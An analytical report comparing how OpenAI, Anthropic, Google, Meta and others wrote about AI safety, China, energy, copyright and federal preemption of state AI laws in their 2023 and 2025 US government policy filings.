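- about 130 in the introduction, on what the government should expect of developers

The passages on system cards don't count. They are a borderline case because the cards report test results, and counting them would raise the share to more than 60%.

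About 170 words of OpenAI's 2025 filing, or 3%, count as safety content. They are one paragraph about the office that might oversee a voluntary partnership with AI companies, and four bullet points on what the partnership would do: keep the government informed about AI risks, evaluate foreign models, develop standards for evaluating frontier models, and give companies intelligence about threats. Both are in a chapter whose main purpose is to free companies from state laws. Counting the entire chapter as safety content would raise the share to about 7%, and adding OpenAI's warnings about DeepSeek would bring it close to 10%. That is still only a fifth of the 2023 share.

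Anthropic devoted about 65% of its 2023 comment to safety content. Most of the rest was about liability, copyright, watermarks, antitrust law and public funding for research computers. In 2025 the safety share was about 20%, nearly all of it in a chapter on the government's ability to test powerful models and a closing appeal for companies to share more about how they test them. Both figures exclude advice on protecting AI labs from theft, another borderline case because a stolen model could do a lot of damage. Including it would raise the 2025 share to just under 30%.

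About 8% of Google's 2025 submission is safety text. Most of it is in three consecutive paragraphs near the end, where Google asked the government to build up its ability to evaluate frontier models and to agree on testing standards with other countries. Google also wrote at length about who should be liable for harm and which disclosures the government should oppose. Those passages don't count as safety text because Google's aim in them was to limit oversight. Including them would raise the share to about 15%.

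| Filing | Words (approx.) | Uses of "safety" | Per 1,000 words | Per 1,000, without names or "trust and safety" | Share of text about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2,250 | 9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 50% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5,500 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 7,000 | 35 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 65% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 3,400 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 20% |
| Google, 2025 | 3,500 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8% |

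Unlike the word counts, the shares depend on judgment. Another careful reader might well get 45% or 60% for OpenAI's 2023 comment, but it is hard to see how anyone could get 3% for 2023 or 50% for 2025.

The two measures also rank the companies differently for 2025. Google used the word "safety" less often than OpenAI did, but devoted more than twice as large a share of its text to safety content. Anthropic's count is zero when names are excluded, yet its share is the largest of the three. Platformer's count was therefore a poor guide to which companies were still writing about safety, though it did show how unwelcome the word had become.

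### Which company changed most

OpenAI's safety text shrank more than Anthropic's on the better of the two measures, the share of text about safety, which fell by about 94% for OpenAI and about 70% for Anthropic. On the other measure, word count, the ranking depends on whether names are included. OpenAI's density fell slightly more with names counted, but without them Anthropic's fell more, to zero.

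The share of text about safety fell by 47 percentage points at OpenAI and 45 at Anthropic. But Anthropic started higher and still had a substantial chapter on testing in 2025, while OpenAI had little more than a paragraph and a few bullet points on safety.

Google probably comes third, though this is an inference. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's 2023 comment discussed audits, assessments and certifications as ways to assure people that AI is trustworthy, and the difficulties of carrying them out. Google also described its internal risk assessments and fairness evaluations. A 33-page comment on those subjects must have contained far more safety content than the roughly 280 words in the 2025 filing. It is impossible to tell whether the share of text about safety fell as steeply as OpenAI's.

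Between 2023 and 2025, Google may have written less about overseeing AI in general but slightly more about catastrophic risk. Press summaries of its 2023 comment mention no catastrophic risks, but in 2025 Google asked the government to maintain an ability to evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. This comparison relies on the summaries being a fair guide to the 2023 comment.

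IBM can't be ranked. Carvão and colleagues report that in 2025 it preferred voluntary impact assessments for high-risk systems to mandatory external audits. It still mentioned safety when supporting openly available model weights, a policy that suited its business, arguing that they would lead to technical breakthroughs that "increase safety".

### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in 2025

Microsoft also filed in both rounds. Carvão and colleagues quote from its 2025 response, and PYMNTS's April 2025 news summary, *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, describes it.

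On safety, Microsoft wrote mainly about trust, arguing that people would adopt AI widely only if they trusted "how technology itself performs" and trusted organizations to deploy it successfully. The Harvard researchers report that Microsoft supported sector-specific rules proportionate to risk, with NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework as a reference point. PYMNTS adds that the company supported laws against deepfake fraud and wanted to use AI in defense and cybersecurity. Microsoft also warned of threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

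Microsoft once supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for highly capable frontier models, and it recommended licenses to NTIA in 2023. Neither the Harvard team's account of its 2025 filing nor PYMNTS's mentions licenses. Summaries do leave things out, but a request for licenses in March 2025 would have been so unusual among the companies that both would probably have mentioned it. Microsoft most likely dropped the idea, which would make its retreat on oversight about as large as OpenAI's.

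If Platformer's count is right, Meta never used the word "safety" in its filing. It mostly argued for AI models that anyone can download, calling them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race" and warning against export controls on them. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta also promoted these models to federal agencies for the "secure processing of sensitive data". That claim is about protecting information and has no bearing on whether someone could use a downloaded model to cause mass harm. Platformer pointed out that Meta didn't mention a known case of misuse, in which researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

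Meta's closest earlier filing is its response to NTIA's 2024 consultation on downloadable models. Meta (2024) said that openness leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market", so it was already citing safety as a benefit of openness a year before the Action Plan round. But its main argument, American leadership, was also already in place under President Biden. The 2024 filing began by calling open source the foundation of American innovation and "global technological leadership", and in 2025 Meta called open-source AI the foundation of "continued U.S. leadership". The comparison is loose because the 2024 consultation was specifically about the risks and benefits of downloadable models, but it suggests that Meta had less safety text to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

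Amazon seems to have written the least about safety of the three, although no one has published a count. PYMNTS lists Amazon's priorities as electricity, international standards, training for workers, and moving federal agencies to AI and the cloud. Carvão and colleagues say that Amazon regarded openness as a security risk and wanted controls on the spread of model weights. Such controls would be relevant to misuse, but the passage they quote is a request for more investment in computing systems for classified government work, which Amazon sells.

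## How much space went to China, energy and copyright?

China, energy and copyright took up about 43% of OpenAI's March 2025 filing, while safety took up 3%. The same three subjects took up about 25% of Anthropic's filing and 14% of Google's. In June 2023 OpenAI discussed none of them, and it mentioned electricity only in a list of industries that already need licenses. Anthropic discussed copyright that year only in answer to an NTIA question about intellectual property. It addressed who owns a model's output but not what developers may train on.

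The figures in the table below are approximate and come from a hand count. Where a company gave a subject its own heading, everything under that heading counts toward that subject. OpenAI's infrastructure chapter also covers finance, job training and old government records, so only its passages on electricity count as energy. The China column covers each company's text on export controls, plus about 475 words on competition with China from OpenAI's cover letter. Google's 2023 comment can't be counted from press summaries.

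| Filing | Words | China and export controls | Energy | Copyright | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2023 | 2,250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,150 (50%) |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 5,500 | 1,525 (28%) | 240 (4%) | 600 (11%) | 170 (3%) |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 4,650 | 110 (2%) | 1,300 (28%) | 0 | 400 (9%) |
| Anthropic, June 2023 | 7,000 | 25 (under 1%) | 0 | 275 (4%) | 4,550 (65%) |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 3,400 | 475 (14%) | 365 (11%) | 0 | 680 (20%) |
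| Google, March 2025 | 3,500 | 205 (6%) | 200 (6%) | 100 (3%) | 280 (8%) |

OSTP's 2025 notice listed energy, intellectual property and export controls as suggested topics, but not China. Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Seeks Input from Public on National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the list.

### China as a reason for everything

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI referred to China or its ruling party more than 30 times, or about six times per 1,000 words. Anthropic did so six times and Google twice.

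OpenAI's argument starts with R1, the DeepSeek model released that January. OpenAI didn't claim that R1 was better than American models. It called R1's reasoning "at best on par with several US models" and treated the release as a gauge of how close the competition had become. It concluded that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It then listed four advantages that China has:

- An authoritarian government can quickly direct data, energy, talent and money to AI.
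- Through Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure program, China can pressure countries that need funds into adopting Chinese AI.
- American states are passing AI laws that are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- American law doesn't clearly protect training on copyrighted work, and Chinese developers will probably ignore copyright anyway.

Each advantage corresponds to something OpenAI wanted: government support for infrastructure, a new export strategy, a federal override of state laws, and a favorable copyright policy. The last two advantages are features of American law that OpenAI wanted changed or clarified, more than they are Chinese strengths. Platformer made a similar point, writing that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before the company was widely known.

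Export controls would seem to be the subject where China matters most, and OpenAI gave them its longest chapter. Much of that chapter is a sales plan, though. It builds on the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with different limits on their access to advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but change who belongs in them:

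1. Tier I would take in American allies and any other country that commits to "democratic AI principles" and is unlikely to let chips leak elsewhere. OpenAI wanted to abolish the caps on how much computing power a country could buy.
2. Tier II would shrink to countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III. They could still buy under tighter security requirements, and they could earn promotion to Tier I.
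3. Tier III would be China and a small group of countries aligned with it. They would have no access to American AI systems, and the existing chip controls could expand to cover more kinds of chips and components.

OpenAI asked the government to think of the whole world outside China and its few allies as the "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for everyone who could buy a product. It also wanted a coordinated global ban on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips, which would remove a competitor from that market. OpenAI wrote fewer than 100 words on what China itself should not be allowed to have. The 28% in the table therefore overstates how much OpenAI wrote about China as a threat, because a good part of it is about selling to other countries.

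Anthropic wanted the same rule tightened. The rule let Tier 2 countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and asked for a lower threshold. It also wanted controls on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which matters for the later stages of training. Anthropic also proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

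Google, itself a US cloud provider, objected to the rule because it might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It promised a more detailed analysis in a separate consultation. It also asked for faster export licensing and more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

OpenAI wanted the chip export rule widened, Anthropic wanted it tightened, and Google wanted it made less burdensome. OpenAI's and Google's positions clearly fit their businesses. Anthropic's interest is less obvious, because tight chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors but help every other American developer just as much. Anthropic had also suggested tracking chip transfers and exports of model weights in 2023, long before DeepSeek released R1, so its 2025 position looks less opportunistic than OpenAI's use of China to argue about copyright.

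Google's two references to China are both about patents. Google wanted to protect a procedure that lets companies challenge patents after the patent office has granted them. It said the number of American patents going to Chinese holders had grown by over 30% in a year, and warned that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American AI. Google spent about 260 words on this, more than it wrote about energy or export controls. The problem may be real, but a large technology company would want it solved even if China weren't involved.

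Meta cited competition with China to defend its open models. According to Platformer, it argued that export controls on them would take the United States out of the race and allow "Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard on which the world builds". The reasoning is that developers abroad will use whichever good model is free, and that its makers' values will spread with it. DeepSeek had just released R1 for free, so a Chinese alternative existed. The argument leaves out that Chinese developers can download an American open model as easily as anyone else.

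Ten months before DeepSeek released R1, Meta had told NTIA that American technology should be "the standard on which developers around the world build". DeepSeek only gave Meta a new example for this argument, which it has kept using since. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still criticizing American restrictions in August 2026 on the grounds that they benefit "foreign labs".

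### Energy

The companies disagreed about chips but not about electricity. Google called a potential shortage of new energy supply "the core constraint to expanding AI infrastructure in the near term". It cited a projection that power demand from AI data centers would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) Google wanted faster permits, more transmission lines, better links between regional grids and more training in the building trades. PYMNTS found that Amazon and Microsoft made similar requests. Amazon asked for simpler approval of nuclear projects, and Microsoft wanted a modernized grid and more American manufacturing of grid components.

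Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. It projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then, and it multiplied that figure across the leading developers. Anthropic also argued for the target on security grounds, warning that if American developers couldn't get enough power at home, some might move their work to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where a hostile government could steal their model weights or interfere with their systems.

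OpenAI's March 2025 submission had about 240 words on electricity, fewer than Anthropic's. Its main proposal was a National Transmission Highway Act, which it compared in ambition to the 1956 law behind the interstate highways. The act would speed up construction of power lines, fiber connections and gas pipelines. OpenAI complained that transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete, partly because of disputes over which customers should pay. It also proposed AI Economic Zones, where governments and industry would work together to speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and reactors. Some projects in these zones might skip environmental review under a national security waiver. A third proposal would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize certain orders, to get turbines and transformers to data centers sooner.

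By October, electricity had become OpenAI's largest subject. Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP that the United States should build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity every year to close an "electron gap" with China. He said that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. He described the American figure as "12%" right after a sentence about global growth, but that is only correct as a share of China's total. His target is about double what the United States built in 2024. It also covers ordinary demand and the replacement of old power plants, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 50 gigawatts.

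The energy text grew from about 240 words in March to 1,300 in October, and its share of the filing from 4% to 28%. Some of this growth follows from the October consultation's focus on burdensome rules, such as those that slow permits for power plants. But Lehane also asked for tax credits, loans, grants and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials, none of which repeals a regulation. OpenAI was also planning Stargate data centers with nearly seven gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years, so cheap and plentiful power had become very valuable to it.

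Lehane still mentioned China in the October filing, but only seven times, and he never named DeepSeek or the Communist Party. He presented China mostly as a reason to build power plants and factories, whereas in March it had been a reason to change copyright law and state AI laws.

Of the three subjects, energy is the one that changed circumstances most plausibly explain. Google wrote that the computing power needed for training had historically doubled every six months. At that rate, a frontier training run would need about 11 times as much computing power in March 2025 as in June 2023. More efficient chips would offset some of the increase in electricity use, but a company that saw no reason to discuss the grid in 2023 could have had a genuine reason by 2025.

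### Copyright

Copyright was already a public controversy in 2023, when nearly half of the individuals who wrote to NTIA complained about AI training. OpenAI didn't respond to that complaint in its comment, but its 2025 submission included a chapter of about 600 words on copyright.

The companies' requests all concerned fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. It tends to protect a use that has a new purpose and doesn't replace the original in the market. OpenAI argued that its training meets this test because models learn patterns from works and don't reproduce them for the public. It then made a second argument, about China:

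1. More data makes better models.
2. Chinese developers will have unrestricted access to data, including copyrighted data.
3. Without fair use, American developers won't.
4. In that case, "the race for AI is effectively over", and America loses.

The third step is the weak one, because American companies could still pay for copyrighted work if they lost fair use. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the administration in their own submission that AI companies could use their work by "negotiating appropriate licenses with copyright holders", as other industries do. Two newspaper groups also ran editorials against the AI companies' position. Platformer said some training may be fair use, but called it "absurd" to suggest that paying for data would mean immediately losing the race.

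The companies had an answer to this, though OpenAI didn't give it in its own filing. Google called negotiations with data holders "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy". AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that a licensing scheme set up by law would have to handle royalties for billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. That is a serious objection to a compulsory national scheme, but a weaker one to the private deals with owners of valuable work that Hollywood asked for. None of OpenAI, Google or the coalition estimated what licenses would cost, so nobody can tell whether losing fair use would end the race or just make it more expensive.

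The companies also asked the government for different things. Meta wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use. Courts decide what counts as fair use, so an order could state the administration's opinion but not settle the matter. OpenAI, which the *New York Times* was suing for copyright infringement, asked the government to monitor court cases and weigh in "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". Google made its request in about 100 words and didn't mention China, which suggests that a company could argue for fair use without invoking a race. In its public summary of the filing, Google wrote about "fair learning" and didn't use the word "copyright".

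Anthropic's zero in the copyright column is misleading. Its own March filing doesn't mention copyright, but Anthropic belonged to AI Progress, which sent OSTP about 2,200 words almost entirely on that subject. The table therefore understates how much the companies said about copyright. It may also understate how much they said about safety, which the Frontier Model Forum covered on behalf of some of them.

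The coalition also wanted a ban on governments compelling companies to "transfer, disclose, or provide access to" source code, algorithms and datasets. AI Progress was mainly worried about competitors and about having to reveal training data. But the ban could also stop a government auditor from demanding to see how a company built a dangerous model, if it were read broadly.

None of this persuaded the administration to take a public position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which didn't mention whether training counts as fair use. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called this a "surprising snub" to the industry. OpenAI left copyright out of its October filing. That is a little odd for an issue that was supposed to decide the race, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had lost interest, because the consultation was about federal regulations.

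### Did the new subjects push safety out?

A company can lower the share of its text about safety just by writing more about other subjects. OpenAI's filing more than doubled in length between 2023 and March 2025, so this must explain some of the fall. If OpenAI had kept all 1,150 words of its 2023 safety text and added new subjects until the filing reached 5,500 words, safety would still have made up 21% of it. Safety made up only 3% because OpenAI also cut about 980 words on the subject, or 85% of what it had written in 2023.

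OpenAI could have kept a good part of its 2023 safety text within the page limit. It used about 480 words, nearly three times what it wrote about safety, on a passage about human ingenuity that moves from the domesticated horse and the printing press to the falling price of AI. Shortening that passage would have made room without removing any requests on China, energy or copyright.

Displacement explains Anthropic's cuts even less well. Its filing shrank by about 3,600 words and its safety text by about 3,870, so everything else grew by fewer than 300 words in total. Its new material on export controls and energy comes to 840 words, little more than a fifth of the length of the safety text it removed. Some of the removed text was repetition, but most was substantive. Anthropic also left five available pages unused.

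Other topics could also have displaced safety in a way that word counts miss. An official reading thousands of submissions will remember only a few requests from each company, so officials' attention may limit companies more than page length does. OpenAI organized its March filing into five chapters, on state laws, exports, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI, and put its few lines on testing in the first. If OpenAI thought it could press only five requests, those topics did displace safety. But Anthropic was writing for the same officials, and it made government testing of AI models its first recommendation.

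OpenAI's October filing is the best evidence that the new subjects and safety can coexist. Its energy text is more than five times as long as in the March filing, and its safety text grew from about 170 words to 400. The 400 words exclude passages asking for relief from state laws or foreign rules, which would bring the total to about 580. The October filing is four pages shorter than the March one but uses the word "safety" 11 times, up from three.

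Most of this text still suited a consultation about burdensome rules. For example, export law can treat sharing sensitive weapons-related information with a foreign employee as an export. OpenAI therefore asked for general permission to do safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without a lengthy license process. It also asked the government to give CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, enough staff and technical resources to evaluate models, and to have it report on that work every year. Lehane placed these requests in the last of four chapters and, rather strangely, introduced all four as ways to reach 100 gigawatts of new energy a year.

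## Why did companies ask Washington to override state AI laws?

By March 2025 states were writing AI laws much faster than Congress was, and some of their proposals would have put binding safety duties on frontier developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and IBM all asked the Trump administration for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state law on the same matter. Anthropic did not ask for it. The four companies were much vaguer about what federal rules, if any, should replace the state ones.

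### Only Congress can do it

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can let states set stricter rules, as it does with the minimum wage, or it can stop them from setting their own rules, which is what the companies wanted for AI.

A president can't override state laws alone, and an agency can do so only where Congress has given it the power, which OSTP lacked. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Google asked the administration to support federal legislation, and IBM wanted it to work with Congress on a bill, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*. In practice, the companies were asking for the White House's political backing.

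The administration later looked for a way to override state AI laws without Congress. Its July 2025 Action Plan directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look into state AI regulations. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, objected in OSTP's autumn 2025 consultation that the FCC "lacks the statutory authority to preempt state AI laws" (*On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority*).

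### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI made preemption the title of its first chapter and presented it as part of an exchange:

1. A company chooses to work with a federal office, probably a redesigned AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Taking part is "purely voluntary and optional".
2. The company keeps the office informed about the risks and abilities of its models and, "where appropriate", gives the government access to them. Agencies can set up testing on their own secure premises.
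3. The government gives the company classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts, and protection for any information it shares.
4. The company also gets "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI gave one example of such a rule, California's SB 1047.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) summarized the deal as relief from state rules "in exchange for voluntary access to models".

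SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anthropic had suggested the same computing threshold for its registry in 2023. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so when OpenAI later asked for protection from state laws, it was presumably worried about the next such bill. The article *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* singled out SB 1047, among the hundreds of state bills, as the one OpenAI wanted to escape.

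Under the proposed bargain, the government would take on much more than companies would. The proposal doesn't require companies to pass a test, fix a problem or delay a release. The office would coordinate standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models, but OpenAI didn't say that participants would have to meet them. A company could get liability protection just by joining. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's cover letter, where the company says developers should have freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" and "being held accountable when they don't".

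OpenAI also left unclear how many state laws it wanted to override. It opens the chapter by promising relief from "781 and counting" AI-related bills, but the last bullet point mentions only rules on frontier model security, which would leave out a state law on deepfakes or hiring software. The protection also seems to cover only "participating companies", which would be an odd kind of preemption, since a developer that stayed out would still have to obey the state law. OpenAI didn't explain how Congress should write such a provision.

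There is still a reasonable case for the partnership in this deal, but it doesn't explain why states should have to give up their laws in exchange. Federal agencies know things about weapons that no state does, and regular access to unreleased models would be valuable to them. If Congress was never going to pass a licensing law, the government might have learned more from a voluntary arrangement that companies joined than from a strict proposal that failed in committee.

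### What OpenAI reversed

OpenAI's preference for a national rule in 2025 was consistent with its 2023 support for licensing future highly capable models, because it had never said that states should issue the licenses. The voluntary part of the 2025 plan also had a precedent, since in 2023 OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments for the products it was selling at the time.

In 2023, OpenAI outlined a system in which developers planning unusually capable models would have needed a license. Under its 2025 proposal, those developers could choose not to deal with the federal office at all. OpenAI had also accepted in 2023 that the law might impose new duties on developers, but by 2025 it wanted the law to protect them from duties that others might impose.

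By March 2025, OpenAI had released models well beyond those of June 2023, and it told OSTP that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Even if its licensing proposal was meant only for future models, those models either already existed or were very close. OpenAI neither repeated the proposal nor explained why it had dropped it.

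SB 1047 makes OpenAI's reversal easier to see because the bill was milder in one important way than what the company had supported in 2023. It required no license, so a developer that followed its own safety plan could train and release a model without asking for permission. The bill was stricter in other ways, especially in letting the attorney general sue, and it would have been a state law rather than a federal one. Still, OpenAI could have asked Congress to replace SB 1047 with a federal license, in line with its 2023 proposal, but it asked for a voluntary office instead.

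### Google and liability for misuse

Google asked the administration to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development". It called preemption "properly a federal prerogative" and said it would create a unified national framework focused on national security. Google made a similar request about privacy law. Technology companies had complained for years about differences between states' privacy laws.

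Google's proposed national framework would have placed few obligations on developers. Google wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations for major risks. In a passage about foreign regulation, it also stated as a general principle that governments should not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models.

Google went further than OpenAI on liability. It argued that whoever has the most control over a stage of an AI system's life should be responsible for that stage. A hospital knows how its doctors use a diagnostic tool, for example, but the company that trained the underlying model may not. Google concluded that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Developers would instead give their customers documentation, such as an account of how they trained the model.

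Platformer objected that Google would escape responsibility even if someone used a future version of its main AI model, Gemini, to create a new pathogen. The criticism is fair, and Google's own principle supports it. A developer decides what a model learns, which requests it refuses and whether to release it at all, and those decisions determine whether a stranger can get help with a pathogen. Documentation would be useless here, because the person misusing the model isn't trying to comply with anything. That person also couldn't pay for the damage.

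Google's position is more persuasive for ordinary misuse. A developer liable for every fraudulent email written with its model might stop offering general-purpose models altogether. Anthropic had made much the same point in 2023, but it had also suggested penalties for companies that failed to test properly. Those penalties would spare careful developers, an exception missing from Google's sentence.

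### Meta and the investors

Meta told OSTP that differing state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment" and called for preemption, according to Carvão and colleagues. PYMNTS reports that Meta complained about compliance costs and stifled innovation. Meta had another reason, not given in either account, to worry about laws like SB 1047. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor its use or take it back, so any law that held developers responsible for later uses would affect Meta more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

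Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, were the most hostile to regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest, published a summary of its filing, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). It wanted the federal government to lead on AI models because the market for them is national, and to leave states the job of "policing harmful conduct within their borders". Under this proposal, a state could prosecute someone who used AI to commit fraud, but it couldn't tell a developer how to build or test a model.

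The firm didn't want Washington to do that either. It argued that American law regulates how people use technology and not how companies make it, and pointed out that no law dictates how to build a computer. But laws do regulate how companies make aircraft and medicines, two of the industries OpenAI had compared itself to when it supported licensing. The firm's argument depends on whether punishing people afterwards is enough. That works reasonably well for fraud, where courts can convict the offender and victims can sometimes get their money back, but it would do little good after an attack that killed thousands of people.

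Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that complicated rules hurt startups most, since some have no lawyer on staff. General Catalyst's policy institute made a similar case for a national standard, citing "startups with limited resources". True Ventures, a smaller firm, warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass" and called state requirements for algorithmic impact assessments (written reviews of a system's possible harms) a "gut punch to startups". It also proposed a "SAFETY Act for AI", named after a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling anti-terrorism technology.

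These are good objections to a law that covers every business using AI, but not to SB 1047. Its $100 million threshold would have left out nearly every startup, and the companies above it had large legal departments.

### Who else asked, and who didn't

PYMNTS found that Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which don't build frontier models, also wanted federal law to override state AI rules. IBM's request matters more for comparing the two years, because IBM had less to fear from a law about catastrophic risk. A bank or software supplier with customers in 50 states has an ordinary commercial reason to prefer one set of rules.

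TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, had the most specific plan. It asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". Under that wording, the state laws would stop before national standards replaced them, with no deadline for adopting the standards.

Anthropic didn't ask for preemption in its March 2025 filing. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), a forum post published the day after the filing, lists the filing's subjects as government testing of models, export controls, security at AI companies, energy, government use of AI, and tracking the technology's economic effects. Anthropic didn't defend state laws in the filing either, so the omission doesn't prove that it wanted them. But it had been more sympathetic to California's SB 1047 than its competitors had. After lawmakers amended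 the bill in August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

It is less clear whether Amazon and Microsoft asked for preemption. PYMNTS lists no such request from either. Carvão and colleagues include Amazon among the companies that favored preemption, but they don't quote any passage where Amazon asked for it.

### What had changed in the states

When they wrote to NTIA in June 2023, the companies had little to ask Washington to override, because no state was close to regulating frontier models. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, and its requirements included impact assessments. A few months later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all opposed, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

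OpenAI was already arguing in August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Joe Biden was still president, and DeepSeek's R1 was months from release. This is good evidence that state legislation prompted the request to override state laws, and that Trump's return and Chinese competition only made the request easier to make. The new administration did affect the terms companies could expect. A company that asked Biden's officials to override state safety laws would have had to expect federal safety rules in return, while Trump's officials had just revoked the main federal order on AI safety.

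In just over two months before OpenAI filed in March 2025, state legislators had introduced the 781 bills it cited. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) said that preemption could eliminate them all "instantly". The figure exaggerates the immediate burden, since companies did not yet have to comply with any of these bills and most bills never become law.

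The companies were right, however, to expect more state AI laws. By August 2025, five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws, and OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another push in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) reports that every state considered AI legislation in 2025 and 38 adopted some, but it found no significant federal legislation or regulation.

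### One national rule, or none

The practical case for a national rule is strong. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily make one version for California and another for Texas. If states disagree about what to test or when to report an accident, the developer has to satisfy all of them, and some of that effort goes into paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Federal officials also have the classified knowledge to judge whether a model could help with a nuclear or biological weapon.

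Supporters also made a democratic argument. In *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a June 2025 summary of its plans, the Senate Commerce Committee wrote that "a single state should not have the power to set AI rules" for the whole country. California can come close to doing that because so many AI companies are based there and none of them wants to give up Californian customers. This argument is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If every developer follows California's rules everywhere, there is one national standard in practice, and the objection is that California set it.

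OpenAI's complaint that state laws are hard to enforce against Chinese companies applies equally to a federal law. Federal inspectors couldn't easily visit DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou, and neither could state inspectors. The complaint is therefore an argument against any regulation of American developers, and gives no reason to prefer a federal rule to a state one.

Critics replied that preemption makes sense only if a federal rule replaces the state ones. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds argued that a federal standard must meet or exceed the protections that states offer, and that preemption combined with voluntary commitments is "simply an attempt to escape regulation altogether". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told OSTP that state legislatures had begun to grapple with whether AI systems are fair and comply with the law. Carvão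 and colleagues found that civil society groups generally welcomed such local experiments.

The critics have the stronger argument about the March 2025 filings. If Congress had granted OpenAI's and Google's requests as written, it would have replaced state rules on frontier models with voluntary testing. General laws on fraud or negligence would have survived, but OpenAI also wanted liability protection, and Google wanted no liability for misuse. A company can support a single national rule in good faith, but it needs to specify what that rule is.

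Some people in the industry thought a moderate federal law would protect developers from a much harsher one later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that the lack of a federal framework was "creating a vacuum", and he worried that something extreme would fill it after an accident or misuse.

### What became of the requests

Congress came close to giving the companies more than they had asked for. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. TechNet had asked for a pause only on frontier-model laws, and only until national standards existed, but the House bill contained no national standards.

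The Senate Commerce Committee then tied the moratorium to $500 million for AI infrastructure, offered through NTIA. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and three days later Trump signed the budget law without it.

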